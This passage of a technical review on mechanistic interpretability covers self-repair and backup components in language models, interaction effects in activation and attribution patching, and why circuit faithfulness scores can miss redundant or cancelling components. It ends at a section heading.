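The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the direction responds to the core, and $\text{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution from other sources. A direction with a negative slope is a "counterweight", which helps less as the core's signal gets stronger, and one with a positive slope is a "relay", which passes the signal on.

A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma acts as a counterweight to the core's signal. Its contribution to the correct verdict, summed over the true and false statements of a pair, is about $-2.1$ logits in the intact model ($\lambda=1$) and $+1.1$ when the signal is fully reversed ($\lambda=-1$). A line through these two points has a slope of $-1.6$ and an intercept of $-0.5$. On this line, most of the neuron's opposition to the correct verdict disappears when the signal is removed ($\lambda=0$), and the neuron starts to support that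 verdict about a third of the way from removal to full reversal.

Of 81 directions downstream of a core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. To test whether the responses were linear, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line for each direction at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$, then measured the responses at the half doses. The median error was at most 9% of the direction's range of response, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. Rescaling by layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they audited, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are compatible because swapping a neuron's value does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream the way deleting a head's output does.

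They also found that the slopes can be partly predicted from the weights. The more closely a direction's input weights align with the vector that the core writes, the steeper its slope tends to be, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four models. The same alignment predicts a direction's effect in the intact model about as well, so it is not specific to compensation.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on one task at one answer position, and they claim it only for doses between $-1$ and 1 because the response levels off beyond $\lambda=-1$. They chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about networks in general. The law fits well at two intermediate doses, but some other smooth curve could too. They did check the law on the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention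 can reach follow it, all as counterweights.

Dormant backups can exist even where the law holds. In the toy backup network with $x=1$, the primary component has the value $(1+\lambda)/2$ at dose $\lambda$, and its backup has the value $(1-\lambda)/2$. The backup is exactly linear in the dose, with a slope of $-\tfrac12$, so it would count as a counterweight. Yet it contributes nothing in the intact model, where $\lambda=1$. A linear response is evidence against a sudden switch, but it does not show that a component is active in the intact model.

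A one-at-a-time test can therefore find a counterweight only if the counterweight contributes at $\lambda=1$. Ahmad and colleagues report that some of their candidate directions oppose the verdict in the intact model and others are inert. Noising them one at a time can detect the opposing directions but not the inert ones.

### Opposition between neighbouring layers

If much of self-repair is the release of existing opposition, that opposition should be visible without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a great deal of it in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, for about 100,000 tokens of text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and $-1$ for opposites.

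In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$, and some pairs reached $-0.4$. If the two outputs are equally long vectors, $-0.2$ means that a layer cancels a fifth of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. Two random vectors in a stream of 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a cosine similarity as far from zero as 0.1. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or reinforced each other.

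When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues found the same kind of graded response in single neurons. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer writes candidate features into the residual stream and the next layer removes those that do not fit the context.

Opposed vectors do not by themselves show that pathways cancel, because the part that a layer undoes may be irrelevant to the behaviour a researcher is studying. The result still matters for how far findings from IOI generalise. Only the Phi and GPT-2 families lack the pattern, so GPT-2, the field's usual test model, may understate how much neighbouring layers offset each other in newer models.

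### Why training might leave redundancy

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it cannot depend on any one of them. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it and still repairs itself. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. For the corrections between layers, dropout may even have the opposite effect, since Patrawala and colleagues suspect that it may be why GPT-2 and Phi lack them.

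Self-repair is puzzling in models trained without dropout because nobody ablates components in normal use, so the spare capacity looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can compensate, but they have no direct evidence for this.

Repair may also be a side effect of something useful. McDougall and colleagues found some support for the earlier guess that negative heads guard against confident mistakes. They found that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 is enough to switch GPT-2 small, on balance, from overconfident to underconfident. A head that guards against confident mistakes has to suppress a prediction less whenever that prediction gets weaker, including when an ablation weakens it.

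Rushing and Nanda propose a broader version, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers move the current prediction in the residual stream closer to the right answer, instead of each layer having a fixed job in a long chain. If a head fails to copy a name it should have copied, the signal that a name is needed stays in the stream, and a later head with the same ability can respond to it. In support, they report that the backup name movers copy names on more general text. When they fed these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the heads began copying names on the IOI task too.

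On this view, "backup" is a misleading name for a head that performs its own function on other inputs and only looks idle on IOI prompts. Wang and colleagues similarly wrote in 2022 that training is unlikely to keep two perfectly redundant modules, but that modules can easily look redundant on a small part of what the model does. The hypothesis does not fit everything. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads and previous token heads are not self-repaired, perhaps because the model relies on them in every context.

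Some redundancy may have no function. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a single attention layer simple enough for an exact mathematical description of its training. The heads specialise in stages, and surplus heads keep adding variance to the output unless the formula that normalises attention suppresses them. Earlier work found surplus heads harmless in the limit in another simplified setting, regression from examples in the prompt. A layer with more heads than its task needs can thus end up with spare heads that training does not remove. But the model has no residual stream or second layer, so it cannot show why a head would respond to the removal of an earlier one.

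In OLMo 7B, the opposition between neighbouring layers was missing after 5% of training, had appeared by 21%, and then grew stronger, so the network learns it rather than it being a by-product of the architecture. Fine-tuning does not create the counterweights either, since Ahmad and colleagues found the same ones responding in the base versions of their four models.

### A behaviour with no compact replacement

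Redundancy also occurs outside IOI. Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable connections in five Pythia models on a copying task, and found them again when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement. But at least one behaviour appears to have little redundancy.

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied whether a model predicts a person or a thing as the next word. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a thing, such as a storm. They compared the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people with that of a similar number of nouns for things. They then used EAP-IG to find a circuit in each of four models that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. The circuit contained 1.7% of the connections in Qwen 3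 and 7% to 13% in the other models.

To look for a backup, they deleted the circuit, ran EAP-IG again on the rest of the model, and tested the best new circuits at many sizes. They also repeated the search after deleting only the 20 highest-ranked connections. On their scale, 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is the performance of a model in which every connection carries the corrupted prompt.

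| Model | Best new circuit after deleting the whole circuit | Best new circuit after deleting the top 20 connections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0002 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0001 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

The second search could hardly have succeeded. When Punzo and colleagues ablated the top 20 connections and left the rest of the model running, performance was already between 0.01 and 0.06, so there was almost no behaviour left for a new circuit to explain. This makes the finding stronger in one respect, because it doesn't depend on how well EAP-IG finds backups. The damage was also specific to those connections, since none of the other sets of 20 they tried brought performance below 0.58.

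The animacy result differs sharply from the IOI result, but the two experiments cut the network in different places. Wang and colleagues removed heads near the end of the computation, when the residual stream already contained the information other heads needed to choose the name. In the animacy circuits, one of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP. Cutting it disrupts the information about the verb before any later component can receive it. Even if several later components were interchangeable, they would all fail together.

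Deleting the whole circuit has a different weakness. A circuit with a tenth of a model's connections may well contain both a primary route and its backup, and deleting it then removes both. Deleting only 20 connections makes this less likely but can leave a backup dormant, because a primary component that has lost its connection to the output may still suppress its backup, as in the toy network.

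Punzo and colleagues add that a replacement might be spread over too many connections to form a compact circuit, or might show up only with a different metric or different prompts. Their result is good evidence that these models have no second, independent route from input to output for this task, but it doesn't settle whether individual steps along the one route have backups.

Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from late layers, partly because direct effects are hard to measure elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues note that the method becomes less reliable the further a component is from the output. Early components could be less redundant than late ones, as the animacy result and the impression about induction heads would suggest, or their backups could be harder to detect. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small barely affects its performance on IOI, but removing 20 connections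 eliminates almost all its performance on animacy, so redundancy on one task is a poor guide to redundancy on another, even within a single model.

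## How interactions and cancellation distort patching scores

Self-repair makes a component's measured effect depend on what the rest of the network is doing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues worked out how this dependence enters activation patching scores. They start from causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that bypasses it. In a language model, the treatment is the switch from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and the intermediate variable is the patched component's output. The rest of the effect bypasses the component through the residual stream.

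### Four runs of the model

Let $Y(r,m)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $r$ while one component takes its value from prompt $m$. Write 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. There are four possible runs:

- $Y(1,1)$ is the ordinary clean run.
- $Y(1,0)$ is the clean run with a corrupted value in the component (noising).
- $Y(0,1)$ is the corrupted run with a clean value in the component (denoising).
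- $Y(0,0)$ is the ordinary corrupted run.

Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE) and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

$$\mathrm{NIE}=Y(1,1)-Y(1,0),\qquad \mathrm{PIE}=Y(0,1)-Y(0,0).$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction effect:

$$\mathrm{INT}=\mathrm{NIE}-\mathrm{PIE}=Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)-Y(0,1)+Y(0,0).$$

So NIE = PIE + INT, and every noising score includes the interaction. (Some statisticians call the PIE the "natural indirect effect.") If a component's contribution did not depend on the rest of the model, the interaction would be zero and the two kinds of patching would give the same score. The interaction is negative if the component contributes less when the rest of the model is clean than when it is corrupted, and positive if it contributes more.

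The earlier toy networks give the simplest examples:

| Network | Component | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y=\max(a,b)$, either is enough | $a$ or $b$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $y=\min(a,b)$, both are needed | $a$ or $b$ | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Dormant backup | $p$ (primary) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| | $b$ (backup) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancelling pathways | $u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The backup $b$ has no interaction because it has the same value on both prompts, so patching it never changes anything. The component $u$ has no interaction because its network is linear, and its two paths cancel regardless of what the other components do. Zero interaction therefore does not show that a component is unimportant, and measuring interactions does not reveal cancelling pathways.

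### The scores of the IOI heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompts kept the template but replaced all the names, so that no name occurred twice. Some of the heads came out as follows, with ranks out of 144 in brackets:

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
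| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | +1.062 | 1.082 (2) |

Putting the clean value of head 9.9 into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Putting its corrupted value into the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294, because the interaction offsets nearly nine tenths of the pure effect. For head 9.6, the interaction is larger than the pure effect, so corrupting the head raises the logit difference. Ranking heads by noising therefore places 9.6, the second-strongest name mover, among the three most harmful heads in the model.

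The backup heads also rank lower by noising than by pure effect. The four that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect. By noising, three of them rank between 15th and 21st, so a circuit of 26 heads would still include them, but head 9.0 falls to 128th.

Ranking by the pure effect instead would lose most of a different group, the circuit's nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. Their pure effects are close to zero or slightly negative, and only head 5.5 makes the top 26, while noising puts all nine there. These heads detect that a name has occurred before and pass this on, but in the corrupted run the rest of the model is processing a prompt without a repeated name. That prompt doesn't contain "Mary" either, so the later heads would have nothing useful to copy even if one of these signals reached them.

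Finding all the groups therefore requires both measurements, which take two patched runs per head instead of one. The pure effect also varies widely across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than its average for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads.

### When the interaction is small

The size of the interaction depends on three things. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the difference in everything that goes around it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

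$$\mathrm{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B .$$

Here $\bar H$ is an average of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the later layers depart from a linear function. The interaction is zero if the component does not change, if nothing else changes, or if the later layers act linearly.

Similar prompts should therefore give small interactions, and they do. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising scores was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word, and 0.919 for IOI when the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names. It fell to 0.509 for IOI when all the names changed, and to 0.513 for the task of completing a later year. The correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 on IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on the year task in GPT-2 XL.

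Researchers should not always use similar prompts, because a prompt pair that suppresses interactions can also hide heads that act through them. With swapped names, the interactions almost disappear, but none of the induction heads makes the top 26, since their noising effects consist almost entirely of interaction.

The same formula explains why some popular benchmarks are too easy. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so researchers already know the correct circuits of the resulting models. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on such models. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects mostly add up. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark and found no interaction above 0.00001 in 99 of them, for any component and any pair of inputs.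 In the other 30, nearly half of the patches that changed the output still had no interaction.

A method can therefore do very well on most of these programs without being tested on a redundant pair like the one in $\max(a,b)$. The result does not rule out cancelling pathways, which would also have zero interaction.

### Interactions among several components

Circuit discovery scores components separately but then removes whole sets of them, so it matters how the separate effects combine. Let $Y(\varnothing)$ be the logit difference in the clean run, and $Y(A)$, $Y(B)$ and $Y(AB)$ the logit difference after noising $A$, $B$ or both. The joint effect is

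$$Y(\varnothing)-Y(AB)=\mathrm{NIE}(A)+\mathrm{NIE}(B)+\mathrm{xINT}(A,B),$$

where the cross-interaction is $\mathrm{xINT}(A,B)=Y(A)+Y(B)-Y(AB)-Y(\varnothing)$. It equals the amount by which $A$'s noising effect grows once $B$ is already out of action. With three components there are three cross-interactions between pairs and one among all three. With $n$ components there are $2^n-n-1$, which is about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

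Redundancy produces a negative INT but a positive cross-interaction, because the two measures subtract in opposite orders. The cross-interaction is $a$'s effect with $b$ corrupted minus its effect with $b$ clean. In $\max(a,b)$, the output falls only when both components are noised, so the cross-interaction is +1 and each component's INT is −1. Gong and colleagues found that noising the name movers and their backups together did nearly twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, which implies that these heads' cross-interactions are positive on balance. For a random set of the same number of heads, the joint damage was roughly equal to the sum of the separate effects.

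Cross-interactions can also be large and negative. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. It fell by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads, and the drop was smaller in this condition on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. No single number describes what the other 118 heads contribute, because their effect depends on whether the circuit is working. They help the model while it is, and ablating them then lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

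**Backup heads that barely depend on the name movers.** Three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers (heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. Each head's cross-interaction with the three name movers together is at most 0.02. This is unexpected because all four heads have negative interactions (INT), which suggests that they should matter more when the name movers aren't working. The negative INT of these three heads must come from some other difference between the two prompts, or from a combination of changes that this test does not cover.

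Removing the name movers does change the effects of other heads. Noising head 10.2 has an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 without the name movers. Head 11.2 normally favours the wrong name, with an effect of −0.36, but without the name movers its effect is +0.24. This head accounts for more than half of the summed cross-interactions of all eight backups. The effect of negative name mover 10.7 also changes sign, from −1.25 to +0.27. A head's own interaction shows that its effect depends on something, but finding out what requires removing the other component as well.

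All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine earlier heads have negative cross-interactions, down to −0.503 for heads 8.6 and 5.5. This is expected if the heads form a chain in which the earlier one supplies the signal that the later one passes on, since removing the earlier head reduces the later head's effect. But the sign alone does not identify the relationship. The S-inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions with the negative name movers, even though the two groups are not redundant with each other; instead, removing head 8.6 roughly halves the harm the negative heads do.

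**Redundant MLPs in another circuit.** The same test also revealed redundancy in the task of completing a later year, where earlier researchers had described the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small mostly as a chain. Ablating MLP 1 lowers performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, a sum of 0.891, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. MLP 2 also overlaps with MLP 3. Nobody had tested these MLPs in combination before, which suggests that other published circuits may contain overlaps missed for the same reason.

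Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain geometrically why single patches miss such effects. Suppose head $A$ feeds head $B$, and describe their outputs by one number each, $a$ and $b$. Patching $A$ lets $B$ respond, and in the simplest case $b$ then follows a line $b=ma+c$. Patching $B$ leaves $A$ at its clean value $a_0$. Single patches therefore only reach states on two lines, and the term

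$$(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

is zero on both. One can add any multiple of this term to a theory of the two heads without changing what it predicts for a single patch. Among polynomials up to degree three, single patches leave 30.0% of the dimensions undetermined for two components and 71.4% for five.

Trained models do not follow exact lines. In 185 runs with GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches always gave some information about the interaction. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction's mean square was more than ten times larger on the states that joint patches reached than on those that single patches reached.

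An interaction that is hard to see may also be small. In the IOI circuit, Kadu and colleagues fixed a name mover's output and then changed an upstream S-inhibition head. In the median run, the name mover's effect on the logits changed by 2.62% of its typical size. They call the result exploratory. An S-inhibition head works by steering the name mover's attention, and fixing the name mover's output blocks that influence, so the experiment doesn't measure it.

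### Cancellation in gradient estimates

All the scores so far come from exact patching, which needs a separate run for every component. Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens if each neuron at each position is counted separately. For models of that size, researchers use attribution patching (AtP), which multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient, as EAP does for edges. AtP estimates the noising effect, so even a perfect estimate would include the interaction.

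In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) traced attribution patching's false negatives to two causes, the first of which is saturation. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one word, small changes to its input barely affect its attention, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a full patch might redirect the attention completely. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what follows, which adds less computation than two ordinary runs.

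The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so exact patching gives 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1.0, the estimated total is zero. The same error would matter little if both effects had the same sign.

Their method for breaking the cancellation, GradDrop, computes the estimate once for each of the $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. This has the same result as holding the layer's output at its clean value. It then averages the absolute values:

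$$\hat c(n)=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big| ,$$

where $\hat I_\ell(n)$ is the estimate for component $n$ without layer $\ell$. The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. In the example, suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.0, and dropping any other gives zero, so the score is 1/11, or about 0.09. That is small, but no longer zero. The extra cost is one backward pass per layer, or about half that if one reuses intermediate results.

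Kramár and colleagues call AtP with both repairs $\mathrm{AtP}^*$. They tested GradDrop on Pythia-12B with a prompt about the country that Barcelona is in. For two of the three neurons whose ranking GradDrop improved most, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, so indirect effects cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop helps less when averaging over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another, so Kramár and colleagues recommend leaving it out in that setting.

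Patching random subsets of the components that attribution patching (AtP) ranked low can estimate how large a missed effect could be. The estimate assumes that the effects of the components in a subset roughly add up. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for each one is off by the sum of its interactions multiplied by the fraction of components in each subset. Smaller subsets reduce this error but require more runs.

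Kramár and colleagues treat exact patching as the correct answer throughout. They concede that it can underestimate a component's importance when later ones compensate, and suggest that GradDrop may partly help, since one of its terms leaves out the compensating layer. In the toy network with cancelling pathways, if $u$, $a$ and $b$ are in three successive layers, dropping $a$'s layer or $b$'s layer leaves one path of strength 1, and GradDrop gives $u$ a score of 1, whereas exact patching gives 0. If $a$ and $b$ share a layer, GradDrop removes both paths together and also gives $u$ a score of 0.

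But Kramár and colleagues intend their method as a filter, followed by exact patching of the top candidates to remove false positives. Exact patching of $u$ changes nothing, so this step would discard the component that GradDrop found.

### A second-order correction

A different approach is to improve the estimate itself. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the effect of changing a component's output by $\delta$:

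$$\Delta=\underbrace{g^{\top}\delta}_{\text{AtP}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta}_{\text{correction}}+\text{remainder}.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the Hessian with respect to that component's output. AtP keeps only the first term. Calculating all of $H$ would take far too much compute, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$, which another backward pass gives by differentiating the scalar $g^{\top}\delta$. On GPT-2 small, this raises the total time per prompt for all components from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds.

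When $\delta$ is large, the remainder can outweigh the correction. Dividing the change into $K$ smaller steps and correcting each one then takes $2K$ backward passes and shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to $1/K^2$. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | AtP | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
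|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works very well for IOI in several models but much less well for facts, where a large error remains even after five steps. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshoots and doubles the error. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, are about as accurate as the five-step correction but would take around 25 GPU-days per task on Llama 3.1 8B. The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models.

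Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error comes from how the later network responds to the patch, not from the patched component's own curvature. For MLP neurons, the two kinds of curvature differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%.

Such errors can exclude a head from the circuit. Head 4.11, a previous token head in the IOI circuit, has a true effect of 0.765 and ranks seventh. AtP estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. To save time, one can correct only the estimates whose second-order term is large compared with the first-order term. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but almost two thirds of the flags were false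 alarms.

Exact measurements can also help in a way that takes less compute. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. They patched a small sample exactly and shifted all the other estimates by the median error, which lowered the average error by up to 26% with the same amount of compute. Each component's error also tends to be similar across prompts, and corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79%.

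### What exact patching still misses

These repairs all try to reproduce the result of exact patching, so none of them removes the interaction. The following network makes the difference clear:

$$y=a+b-ab .$$

For inputs of 0 and 1, this equals $\max(a,b)$, but it is smooth, so gradients work properly. With both inputs at 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the methods give these scores:

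| Measurement | Score |
|---|---|
| AtP for $a$ | 0 |
| AtP with second-order correction for $a$ | 0 |
| Exact noising of $a$ | 0 |
| EAP-IG for $a$, with many blends | 0.5 |
| Exact denoising of $a$ | 1 |
| Exact noising of $a$ and $b$ together | 1 |

The first three agree perfectly, so there is no approximation error to correct, yet all three miss a component that can produce the full output alone. If one expands the output to second order in the changes of all the components, the reason is easy to see:

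$$\Delta y\approx\sum_i\left(g_i^{\top}\delta_i+\tfrac12\,\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\delta_i\right)+\sum_{i<j}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\delta_j .$$

AtP estimates the first term in the brackets, the correction adds the second, and exact patching of one component measures both along with any higher-order terms. The last sum contains the interactions between pairs and is zero unless at least two components change. In the example, everything in the brackets is zero and the whole effect is in the last sum. Zhang and Wang leave this sum out because the number of extra passes needed to compute it grows with the square of the number of components. They say that their method does not address whether a circuit is complete. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that accurate scores for separate components do not imply a faithful circuit.

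EAP-IG does better here, as it did with $\min(1,a+b)$, because it changes all the components together. Zhang and Wang point out that its scores therefore mix a component's own effect with its interactions, which they reasonably count as a reason not to treat EAP-IG as an estimate of exact patching. This mixing is useful for finding redundant components, although the score does not show how much of it comes from interactions.

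Approximation errors still matter in practice. Circuits built with the multi-step correction had better faithfulness scores than those from EAP or EAP-IG in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was IOI in Gemma 2 2B, where EAP-IG did much better on one of the two measures and EAP on the other.

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) reports that redundancy can make gradients and single ablations disagree. Ye trained small transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to reverse or sort lists of numbers, and tested them on longer lists than those used in training. For each head and MLP, Ye compared the size of the loss gradient with the accuracy lost when that component was ablated. The rank correlation between these measures was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting run it was −0.18. The gradient measures sensitivity to changes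 in a component's weights, so the study does not test attribution patching.

Ye calls components "Gradient Bloats" if they rank much higher by gradient than by ablation, and "Hidden Heroes" if the reverse is true. In the sorting models, ablating one Bloat reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Ablating them together reduced it by 43.8 points, which Ye describes as 14 times the damage expected from the individual ablations.

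That figure overstates the interaction because it divides the joint loss by the average loss for one Bloat instead of the sum for all of them. Ye also removed just the top two Bloats in each model, which caused a loss of 25.4 points. Removing two average Bloats would cause a loss of 6.2 points if their effects added up, so a factor of about four is more realistic. Unlike Gong and colleagues, Ye did not compare the results with those for random sets of the same size.

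The ten sorting runs differ widely. In one, ablating single Bloats slightly improved accuracy on average, but ablating them together reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, ablating single Bloats reduced accuracy by 9 points on average, and ablating them together reduced it by only 14, which is no sign of redundancy. Ye concludes that gradients overvalue the Bloats. For the first run, it seems at least as reasonable to say that the gradients were right and the single ablations undervalued the Bloats.

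## What a high circuit faithfulness score leaves open

Researchers usually evaluate a finished circuit by its faithfulness score, but this score doesn't always reveal mistakes caused by misleading scores for single components. A circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score even if it leaves out its backup components.

### Three criteria for a finished circuit

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria. Here, $M$ is the model, $C$ the circuit, $F$ the average logit difference, and $C\setminus K$ the circuit with a set $K$ of its components also ablated.

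- Circuit faithfulness requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small.
- Completeness requires $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- Minimality requires that for every component $v$ in the circuit there is some set $K$ of the other components for which $|F(C\setminus K)-F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))|$ is large.

Circuit faithfulness is the case of completeness where $K$ is empty. Minimality allows removing a set $K$ first, so a backup can be included in the circuit if it matters once the primary component is gone.

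In the earlier toy networks, a circuit can meet one of the first two criteria without meeting the other. Here $F$ is the output $y$ on the clean prompt, and ablated components take their corrupted values.

| Network | Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sufficient components | $a$ alone | 0 | 1 |
| Dormant backup | $p$ alone | 0 | 1 |
| | $b$ alone | 0 | 1 |
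| | $p$ and $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| Cancelling pathways | $c$ alone | 0 | 0 |
| | $u$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 0 | 0 |

In the backup network, the circuit consisting of $p$ alone is faithful because it matches the full network exactly. But it is not complete, because if we remove $p$ from both, the circuit's output falls to 0, while $b$ takes over in the full network and keeps its output at 1.

The circuit consisting of $b$ alone has the same perfect faithfulness score, although $b$ does nothing in the intact network. Because $p$ is outside this circuit, the evaluation ablates it, which activates $b$. A faithfulness score therefore can't distinguish a primary component from its backup.

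However, the completeness test does not detect missing cancelling pathways. Removing $c$ lowers the output to 0 in both the one-component circuit and the full network, so the circuit looks complete even though it omits $u$, $a$ and $b$. All six circuits in the table also pass the minimality test.

Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme for AI safety, describe a similar problem in an online post. In their example, one node does the whole task, and two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. The circuit passes all three tests with or without this pair. If it includes only one of the two, it fails completeness, and removing that node makes it pass, even though the test is meant to detect missing parts. They suggest that minimality should test groups of components instead of single ones. They also see arguments for and against requiring a circuit to contain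 its backups, and regard this as a design choice.

The IOI circuit is a real example. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler version that had no backup or negative name movers. The simpler circuit scored slightly better on circuit faithfulness, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for their own circuit. But when they removed whole groups of heads, such as the name movers, the full model kept much more of its performance than the simpler circuit.

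### Too many subsets to test

A full completeness test has to cover every subset of the circuit. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, and testing each one requires ablating it from both the circuit and the model and running both on a set of prompts. The 1,041-edge circuit that edge pruning found in CodeLlama-13B has more than $10^{313}$ subsets.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested a sample of subsets. It included random subsets, each group of heads, and subsets built by a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and the groups gave only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The subsets it found mixed heads from several groups, and nobody has given them a clear interpretation.

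The field's best-known circuit therefore fails its own completeness test when the search is thorough enough. A single subset with a large gap shows that a circuit is incomplete, so small gaps on a sample of subsets don't show that it is complete.

### The ablation is part of the result

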